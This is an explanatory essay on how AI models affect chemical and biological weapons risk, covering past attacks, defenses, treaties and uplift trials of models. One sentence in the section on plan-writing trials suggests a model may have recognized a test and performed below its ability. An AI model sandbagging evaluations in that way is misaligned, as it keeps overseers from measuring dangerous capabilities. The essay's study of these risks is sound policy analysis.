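Individuals and small groups have had little success with biological weapons. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Aum Shinrikyo tried biological agents before it turned to sarin, and is not known to have killed anyone with them. The anthrax letters did kill people, but Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for them, was a trained specialist.

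States have done more harm, though less than their spending might suggest. Japan's army killed large numbers of Chinese civilians with biological agents in the 1930s and 1940s. The Soviet Union later built the largest known program, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the country joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The program's best-known deaths came in 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991 but never used them.

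These cases are good evidence that producing a reliable weapon is hard, even for people with money, laboratories and time. They are weaker evidence about the future, for two reasons. Most programs wanted weapons that a commander could aim at a target, and someone who only wants a contagious agent to spread doesn't need that control. The low numbers may also reflect a lack of interest, as Amodei argues, and not only a lack of ability. States have started and ended programs mainly for political and military reasons, so a scientific advance would not necessarily start an arms race.

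The lack of a catastrophic attack so far is also weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters than it seems. If such an attack had a 6 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 50 years without one. Fifty years without an attack therefore rule out a very high annual risk, but they don't rule out a lower one that most people would still find alarming. And the record comes almost entirely from before anyone could ask an AI model for help.

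### What AI changes

The main change for attackers is that a model can give some of the help that used to require trained colleagues, which weakens the one asymmetry that favors defenders. Bengio and colleagues report that a recent model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That figure comes from a single study, which tested answers to questions, not laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues also note an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or lets beginners attempt things they could not do before.

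An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that AI's help varied between the stages of weapons development, and called the evidence limited and contested. This unevenness matters because a project fails if any necessary stage fails. In an invented example, an attacker must get through five stages, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If AI raises the chance of success to 80 percent at three stages and leaves the other two unchanged, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 49. That is a 64-fold increase, but about 98 percent of attempts would still fail, mostly at the stages where AI didn't help.

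AI has also produced some results for defenders. The same 2025 update reports that AI systems had reproduced complex research on antimicrobial resistance and quickly validated new medical treatments. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US expert panel, made AI its sixteenth technology priority and called for spending on AI-assisted surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs, and methods of tracing an attack to its source. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as attackers' weapons. Both publications set out plans for investment and research, and neither measures how much safer AI has made anyone.

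The difficulty for defenders is that a discovery protects people only once it reaches them. AI shortens some steps much more than others.

| Defense | Where AI can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picking out an unusual pathogen from large amounts of genetic data | Setting up regular sampling before an outbreak |
| Vaccines | Designing candidates | Trials, manufacture and delivery; the international goal is a vaccine within 100 days of detection |
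| Drugs | Finding new compounds, or new uses for old ones | Often years for a new drug; less for one that doctors already use |
| Air disinfection | Little; the equipment exists | Installing it in buildings before an attack |
| Tracing the source | Recognizing engineered sequences and likely laboratories of origin | Gathering proof that would satisfy a court |

*Reinforcing biosecurity*, from the European think tank CFG, combines several of these in one plan, with constant genetic monitoring to find new pathogens, fast vaccine production and measures that slow transmission. One layer isn't enough. Suppose officials detect an outbreak at 100 cases, and cases double every five days. A vaccine that arrives 100 days later would come after 20 doublings, at about 100 million cases. If cleaner air and other measures had stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only 3,200 cases by then,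 and the vaccine would arrive in time to matter.

This makes measures that work before anyone has identified the pathogen especially valuable. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticizes the US system for buying medical defenses mostly on a "one bug, one drug" basis, because each new product can take years and billions of dollars to develop. It argues that air filters, better respirators and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes, could cost much less to deploy and stop people from being exposed at all. A paper in *Scientific Reports* (2024), listed by Longterm Wiki, found that far-UVC markedly reduced the amount of infectious virus in the air of an occupied room. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many infections officials would prevent by installing lamps across a city. Far-UVC lamps may be the most promising defense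 against AI-assisted attacks, even though they have little to do with AI.

Defenders may get new AI abilities first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of any given ability, but the biggest spenders can also build better ones. The leading developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, and could use their best models to prepare defenses before the ability spreads. This head start, or adaptation buffer, helps only if defenders use it. It works well for software, where a company can send out a repair within hours. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so strongly that having better models would not be enough to protect defenders.

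### Defensive acceleration

*Defensive acceleration* means developing and using technology, including AI, to strengthen defenders faster than attackers. It appeals to people who think limits on AI are unpopular or unworkable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends shifting the balance toward safety, often with AI systems that specialize in defense.

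Moulange supports the idea but thinks its advocates have rarely said what it requires. He thinks governments should choose an area that matters, develop the technologies in it that favor defense, and make sure defenders use them. Many projects develop technologies that don't favor defense. Protein design, for example, can help make a treatment about as easily as it can help make something that worsens a disease. Moulange argues that if both sides improve equally, the other asymmetries still favor the attacker, since a pathogen, unlike its treatment, spreads by itself.

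He contrasts this with forensic tools that can show whether someone has engineered a pathogen and where it came from. These tools give attackers no new weapon and may deter them by making punishment more likely. Deterrence should work best against states and organized groups with something to lose, and much less well against a person who expects to die in the attack. It also can't undo an outbreak already under way.

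Moulange's criticism of how these tools reach their users is harder to dismiss. Researchers often publish a model online and announce that it will speed up vaccine development, without checking whether vaccine developers need it or can run it. He wants model developers to involve vaccine developers early and to run randomized trials of defensive uplift, in which some biodefense experts work with an AI tool and others without it. Researchers already run similar trials with novices to estimate the danger from AI. Without equivalent trials for defenders, nobody can say whether releasing a given model would help attackers or defenders more.

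He also argues that experts who work on countermeasures should get the best models before everyone else. Slow government computer systems and tight academic budgets can now leave them with worse tools than a paying customer has. Managed access could correct this, so the same program could both limit attackers and help defenders.

In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Moulange ranked the available responses by how well he expected them to last. He considered access controls useful but insufficient, thought model safeguards were better than ever but probably would not hold in the long run, and rated defensive acceleration the most robust. This ranking does not justify dropping the other two in the meantime, because he says the defenses he wants do not yet exist at the necessary scale, and he warns against releasing powerful models without safeguards while biology still favors attackers.

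*The Defender's Advantage*, by aghuff, is more optimistic. It argues that synthetic biology lets defenders move faster than attackers can, because an attacker must succeed at one particular thing in secret while defenders can build general tools in the open. aghuff makes this conditional on good governance and funding. With that condition, the view is fairly close to Moulange's, and the two disagree mainly about how likely governments are to meet it.

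### Is there a single balance?

The Course Correct's 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that neither biology nor any other field has a single balance. The ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's depends on who is attacking, who is defending and what the attacker is trying to do. Seizing half of a mountainous country may cost three times as much as defending it, while seizing all of it may cost the same as defending it, because the defenders are then spread too thin. Similarly, in biology, frightening a city, killing one person and starting a pandemic are different tasks with different costs, and a measure that makes one harder may not affect the others.

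The essay's most troubling example is a defense that makes an attack more likely. One country has a contagious biological weapon but doesn't use it because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. Its neighbor then builds an impenetrable wall to keep out a different enemy. The wall also protects the country with the weapon from infection, which removes its main reason not to attack.

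The essay illustrates this with invented figures. The wall moves the balance with the intended enemy from 1:2 to 3:1, which favors defense, but the balance with the country that holds the weapon is now 1:50. The geometric mean of 3 and 0.02 is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4, so the system as a whole favors attack. Averaging is only one way to combine such ratios, as the essay notes. The mechanism is still plausible, because a state that had vaccinated its own population against a disease would have less to fear from spreading it.

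The essay uses this to criticize "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that better technology alone will make everyone safe. It calls for more attention to alliances, investigation and political institutions. Its criticism of this belief applies much less to terrorism, as the essay partly acknowledges, because governments are always the defenders there, and defenses such as better air filters in hospitals will not start an arms race with a lone extremist.

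### Lone actors, groups and states

For lone actors, biology currently favors the defender until a working contagious agent gets out. Most people who might want to cause a pandemic lack the skill, and the few known attacks by individuals and small groups caused limited deaths. Once the agent is out, biology favors the attacker, because the agent spreads regardless of who made it. AI could matter most for lone actors, since it may supply the missing skill, and deterrence matters least against them. Safeguards on models and general defenses such as cleaner air both make sense against this threat, and neither has the side effects that The Course Correct warns about.

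Organized groups have more money and patience than lone attackers and can divide up the work. They also have more members who can talk, quit or make a suspicious purchase, which gives investigators more chances to stop them. Defenders probably still have the advantage, but the evidence is a handful of cases. An AI agent that did the work of several specialists could weaken that advantage, because fewer people would need to know about the plot. Tests of individual skill would miss this effect.

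States already have laboratories and experts, so AI help with basic skills adds little for them. Moulange told Wiblin that AI might still let state programs cause worse harm than they could before. States hold back mostly because they fear retaliation and infecting their own people, and new defenses may weaken the second fear. Whether such a contest favors the attacker or the defender depends on which states are involved and what they want. Limits on publicly available models would do little about this threat, because a determined state could train its own.

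## Is chemistry different?

A chemical agent harms the people it reaches and then disperses or breaks down, whereas a contagious agent spreads from person to person. To harm ten times as many people with a chemical agent, an attacker must generally make and deliver about ten times as much of it.

Suppose one batch of a chemical can injure 100 people. If an outbreak starts with 100 people and every case infects two others, it reaches about 205,000 total cases after ten rounds of infection. A chemical attacker would need more than 2,000 batches to injure as many people. Making large quantities requires purchases, deliveries, a building and people to run the equipment, all of which investigators can notice.

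| | Chemical agent | Contagious biological agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | As far as air, water or contact carries it | From person to person |
| Limit on harm | The amount made and delivered | How soon people stop transmission |
| First signs | Usually within minutes or hours, near the release | Days or weeks later, perhaps in another country |
| Materials | Larger amounts, many of them under treaty and export controls | A small sample that grows, and ordinary laboratory equipment |
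| Medical response | Decontamination and, for some agents, antidotes, all needed very quickly | More time to treat each patient, but doctors must also stop the spread |

Chemical attacks are worse than biological ones only in their speed. Victims of a nerve agent may die before an ambulance arrives, so emergency response can avert only part of the harm. In the earlier rule, the case for relaxing limits on chemistry therefore rests on a smaller H (the harm from a catastrophe) and on the chances to stop an attacker beforehand, not on better rescue.

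Some agents fall between chemical and biological weapons. Anthrax is alive but rarely passes between people, so an anthrax attack resembles a chemical one in scale. Toxins such as ricin come from living things but don't reproduce, and both main treaties ban them as weapons. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* alleges that Russia very probably poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies killing him.

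### Two treaties, one with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, including chemicals not yet invented. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty, which has 193 member states. Only Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, according to Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024).

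Inspectors can't check every purpose, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must report. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A plant must report its output of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes a year, and can be routinely inspected above 200 tonnes.

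Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors then visit sites and compare what they find with the declaration. A member state can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

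This system is much better at watching countries than small groups, whose purchases may be far below the amounts that plants must declare. Police, export controls and suppliers who question odd orders have to cover that gap. The system also depends on countries making honest declarations. In 2024 Defense News reported that the OPCW had overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles. In May 2026 OPCW staff, with help from Syria's new government, found a large quantity of weapons that the Assad regime had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW praises Damascus's role in disposing of the legacy of Assad's program* (2026, in Arabic).

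The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no lists of controlled agents, no routine declarations of production and no inspectors. Countries negotiated it during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. Verification is also harder in biology. Inspectors can measure a stock of a listed chemical, but the size of a biological stock means little, because a laboratory can destroy a culture and later grow a new one from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defense secrets.

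A new attempt to strengthen the treaty is under way. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that by the second day of the August session, delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of a draft report on how to do so. That figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because the group works by consensus, Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions, and the United States had raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The chair warned that without agreement, some measures might have to wait for the 2032 review conference. CBW Events also credits the treaty with helping to keep biological weapons from becoming widespread, even without inspectors.

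### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, so it is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Its biological program failed. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. The cult had also killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994.

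*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the fullest study of the cult's two programs, draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the programs fared differently partly because they needed different skills. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The condition about training is important, because the cult's chief chemist had a master's degree in chemistry.

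Aum had the skill to make a chemical weapon and assets usually put at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it never reached the scale of a state's attack. The plant it built to produce sarin by the tonne never worked as planned. In August 2013, the Syrian regime, which had a stockpile of chemical weapons and an army to deliver them, attacked Ghouta with at least ten rockets and killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That is about 100 times the death toll in Tokyo.

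Aum also left plenty of evidence. After the Matsumoto attack, police first suspected a local resident who was himself a victim. By January 1995 a Japanese newspaper had reported traces of sarin by-products near one of Aum's compounds, and police were preparing a raid when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. Chemical production may be easier to detect than biological work, but that protects people only if officials act on the signs.

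Aum Shinrikyo's experience is limited evidence because it is only one group. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the failed biological program a key data point because there are so few others. People who doubt that terrorists can use chemical or biological weapons cite how little Aum achieved with its resources, while those who worry note that a religious cult made a nerve agent at all. The biological program's failure may also reflect the particular people Aum recruited.

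A model that could troubleshoot laboratory work might have helped Aum's biologists more than its chemists, who had already succeeded on a small scale but lacked the engineering to produce large amounts. A test that measures only whether a model helps someone make a small amount of an agent would therefore miss the main limit on Aum's chemical program.

### A model that searched for poisons

The best-known evidence on AI and chemical weapons is an experiment reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). Two of the researchers worked for a company that uses AI to find medicines. Software of this kind normally predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it. The team made it look for toxic molecules instead, and in six hours it proposed about 40,000, some of them related to known chemical weapons. *Artificial intelligence could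 be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof, and as a "wake-up call" for drug discovery.

It showed only that software could generate molecules it predicted would be toxic. Nobody made or tested them, and a molecule that looks deadly on a screen may be unstable or impossible to produce. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This objection is strong in the case of terrorists. Aum used an agent that chemists had known since the 1930s, and a list of 40,000 more would not have fixed the problems at its plant. The marginal risk is small when the attacker's problem is production.

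The objection is weaker for states. A government with skilled chemists might value an unscheduled agent that detectors don't recognize. The schedules can lag behind what states can make, though the ban covers new agents even before they are listed. The OPCW's members added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020, after the Novichok poisonings in Britain. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that public information on these substances is still scarce.

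### Could AI weaken the material controls?

In June 2024 Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, called AI a "high risk" and said nobody could remove the danger completely (Stickings, 2024, *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*). He then set up a group of 15 scientists and industry experts, who worked through 2025 and published their findings in the 2026 report.

Some researchers argue that would-be makers of chemical weapons have been held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, including how to fix problems and increase output, and by limited access to ingredients, equipment and suppliers. AI tools that plan chemical syntheses can lower the knowledge barrier by suggesting routes and conditions. Some vendors offer these tools with little or no check on who uses them.

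The second barrier matters more here because material controls are the main reason to treat chemistry differently. The experts are concerned about automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site do the work. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment. If a customer never buys the ingredients or touches the equipment, authorities who monitor purchases may see only part of what is happening.

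That concern is reasonable but easy to overstate. Someone still has to receive the materials, and with a cloud laboratory it is a company that can check its customers, screen their requests and keep records. A RAND study that the OPCW cites found just 15 organizations running such laboratories, few enough for officials to contact each one. These facilities also mostly serve research, so they don't obviously solve the problem of scale that Aum failed to overcome.

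The experts suggest that developers test chemistry tools for dangerous abilities before release, as Pannu and colleagues propose for biology. After release, they want vendors to verify users and the OPCW to list warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities can look for. The OPCW can't impose any of these measures because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

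AI could also help the OPCW. Inspectors could use it to search decades of declarations for inconsistencies, with a person checking the results. Detectors usually compare a signal with a library of known substances, and models can predict the signals of chemicals that no laboratory has measured. Software can also combine readings from different types of sensors. Suppose two independent sensors each test the air every minute and give a false alarm once in 100 tests. One sensor alone would raise about 14 false alarms a day. Requiring both to go off at once would reduce that to about one a week, but if each catches 95 percent of real releases, both together would catch only about 90 percent.

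Not all member states have embraced these plans. In a statement to the OPCW's executive council, India (2026) asked for consultations on cost and data security and insisted on human oversight of anything that affects verification.

The experts base their case that AI lowers the barriers on reviews of what the tools can do and on the Urbina experiment. Their chapter on synthesis reports no trial comparing people working with and without AI. Such a trial could use a harmless reaction, include both novices and trained chemists, and measure whether participants can increase output as well as make a sample. Results from virology can't substitute for such a trial because the two fields require different practical skills and work in them fails at different stages.

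### One threshold or two?

Companies usually keep chemical and biological weapons under one threshold, and the best argument for doing so is practical. The same model answers both kinds of question, and the same filters, account checks and staff can guard against both kinds of misuse. Toxins also belong to both fields, so separate thresholds could leave a gap or cause disputes about which one applies. A chemical attack may also be more likely than a biological one. Aum's record suggests that a capable group can carry one out, and a threshold designed only for pandemics would not cover it.

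The argument for managing chemical and biological risks separately starts with their difference in scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical attack would kill 1,000 people and an engineered pandemic 10 million. A model that raises the chance of the pandemic by 1 in 10,000 causes 1,000 expected deaths. To cause as many through a chemical attack, it would have to raise the chance of one from zero to 100%. A single limit on how much a model may raise the chance of either event would therefore be either far too strict for chemistry or dangerously loose for biology.

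A joint threshold can also hide gaps in testing. If a developer tests mainly biology and announces that a model has crossed its chemical and biological threshold, chemists may lose useful help without any evidence that the model is dangerous in chemistry. If the biology tests show no serious risk, the developer may release a model whose chemical abilities it has hardly examined.

Developers can keep most of the practical benefits of handling chemical and biological risks together if they share safeguards but test and set limits separately. A sensible threshold for chemistry would be whether a model helps people produce and deliver large amounts of a chemical agent. Crossing it would usually call for filters, user checks and closer work with suppliers rather than a refusal to release. The boundary between chemistry and biology still isn't quite the right one, because the argument from irreversible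 catastrophe applies to agents that spread from person to person, which puts anthrax and ricin in the same group as sarin rather than smallpox.

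## How much do general-purpose models help an attacker?

By early 2025, the best general-purpose models answered practical virology questions better than most virologists. But an attacker needs more than answers, so a model can score very highly on a test and barely raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If a model helps with the step where people usually fail, it might raise that chance a lot, even with a middling score.

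### From a test score to a risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same kind of model as the earlier five-stage example, with an overall chance of success of

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one stage for someone who has completed all the stages before it. The table shows four unnamed stages with invented numbers.

| Effect of the model | Chances at the four stages | Overall chance | Increase |
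|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.001 | – |
| First stage becomes certain | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.002 | 2 times |
| Second and third stages become easier | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.009 | 9 times |

A model that makes the first stage certain would get a perfect score on any test of that stage, yet the attacker would still fail 998 times in 1,000. The attacker is more than four times as likely to succeed overall with the model in the last row, though a tester might find that model unimpressive because the attacker still fails 70 percent of the time at each of the two stages where it helps.

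An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage, and then only one of them has to work. If three independent routes have chances a, b and c, and the attacker can try them all, the chance of completing the stage is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

If the second stage has three routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of passing that stage rises to 0.271 and the overall chance of success to about 0.0027. A model that told the attacker about the other two routes would nearly triple the risk without improving anyone's skills. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that some real stages may work this way, though it describes this as a contested judgment.

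Multiplying average success rates from separate studies can make an attack look harder than it is, because the same people may succeed at every stage. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices can complete each of two stages. About one person will complete both if luck decides who succeeds, but ten will if the same careful people succeed each time.

Researchers who model cybercrime can check their estimates against records of real incidents. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so any figure for the overall chance of a successful attack is a structured guess. Dividing an attack into stages still helps in judging evidence, because even a careful study of an easy stage is weak evidence about the overall chance. Most tests cover stages where the main obstacle is a lack of information, and few cover the later, more physical stages.

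### Knowledge tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created. Its questions are about solving practical problems in laboratory work. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The chance of guessing correctly ranges from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,024, so even experts' scores look low.

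*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use several leading models. The table's scores for models alone come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% |
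| Novices with AI | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 alone (May 2025) | about 35% |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | about 52% |

The finding mentioned earlier, that a model did better than 94 percent of experts, comes from the same test. The model was OpenAI's o3, and the experts were answering questions in their own specialties.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, or by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat that figure, but it is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' numbers of right answers per wrong answer. The effect is still very large, and the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

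Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison is less reliable, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and some of the novices had already worked on testing language models. An ordinary beginner might benefit less from the same chatbot.

Novices using AI also often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3 percent and the models 49.2 percent. The novices ignored good advice, asked poor questions or couldn't tell which of two conflicting answers was right. They were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time. If errors were independent, someone making four such decisions would get all four right about 4 percent of the time.

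In one set of tasks, AI didn't help novices. They scored 58.2 percent without it and 53.4 percent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for these tasks, and they suspect this removed the model's main advantage, which was finding the information. The result is less reliable because the models refused some requests and the instructions contained an error. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a model adds little marginal risk when an attacker already has the right paper.

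### Plans on paper

Writing an attack plan is closer to carrying out an attack than answering questions is, because the writer has to connect the stages. The best-known early study of planning is RAND's 2024 red-team study, in which 36 people played attackers and wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans and plans written with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study tested models from 2023 or earlier, so its results can't support claims about current ones.

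OpenAI published a larger study around the same time, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. These differences weren't statistically significant either, but they are weak evidence that people who already know some biology may gain more.

Later trials by developers found larger effects. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that in Anthropic's trials with experts, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the twofold rise Anthropic had set in advance as a signal of concern. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

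These numbers do not reliably show a trend, because the samples were small and the figures came without uncertainty intervals. For example, if ten people without a model averaged 30 points and ten people with one averaged 59, the ratio would be 1.97. If one person in the first group had scored 20 points more, the ratio would have been 1.84, and most of the apparent difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would have vanished. Opus 4.6's lower result may also be noise, or the model may have recognized the test and performed below its ability.

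A plan's score also doesn't measure its chance of success. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts marked novices' plans against 14 things that a workable protocol should contain. If all 14 were essential, a plan with 12 would score twice as high as one with six, but both would fail. The developer compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, so the trial measured marginal risk rather than uplift over the internet. The trial was small, the result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

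When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, its assessors found no plan that was both much better because of the model and likely to succeed.

### A randomized trial in the laboratory

The strongest evidence on practical work comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The trial cost $1.9m, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

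The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour class in using AI models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so safeguards are unlikely to explain a weak result.

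Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. They were given no instructions and had to find out how to do each task and which supplies to ask for. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

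The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI made anyone worse at the tasks. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76 percent of the time.

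The AI group seemed to do somewhat better on the separate tasks. In that group, 68.8 percent learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 percent and 62.5 percent. That difference is significant, but an analysis that excludes dropouts is more prone to bias. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

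Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

That interval includes both the possibility that AI hindered novices and the possibility that it helped them a lot. If 20 of 100 novices could complete a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 could complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. Under the statistical model, the probability of some benefit is about 86 percent. This is a reason to expect that AI helped a little, but most scientists would want more evidence before calling it a finding, especially because the researchers added this analysis after the main one gave no clear answer.

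The trial lacked statistical power because the work was so hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, from a 6.6 percent success rate to about 12 percent. They would probably have missed an increase that a security official might well consider important. The trial did find no significant difference, but that doesn't show that AI is no help with these tasks.

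The trial does cast doubt on the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot turned beginners into competent virologists, because a tenfold improvement at a typical task is well outside the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the trial gives some confidence there was no large effect.

Small gains could compound over several stages. If a 1.42-fold gain applied separately to each of three stages, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The trial offers little support for this, however, because the estimated gain for completing the core tasks, from the same statistical model, was only 1.32-fold, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

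The conditions of the trial could have biased its results in either direction. A real project would be harder, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the team had simplified some tasks and separated them from each other. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, which the rules of the trial forbade.

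The study's age is a bigger problem. Most participants' work relied on models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of models, and the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test has risen by about half since Claude Opus 4. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

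### What forecasters expected

Before anyone outside the trial knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

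| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone was too optimistic about the novices, and the virologists most of all, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work was to learn. But the virologists misjudged the novices' ability more than the effect of AI. Their forecast with AI was only 1.3 times their forecast without it, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the medians for the whole sample imply that AI would more than double the success rate. There were only 17 virologists, so the close match may be a coincidence.

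The institute also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1tn of damage. After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. That change is modest for such a surprising result, but reasonable, because the trial covered only some stages of an attack and the question also counted laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether a chatbot can teach a novice.

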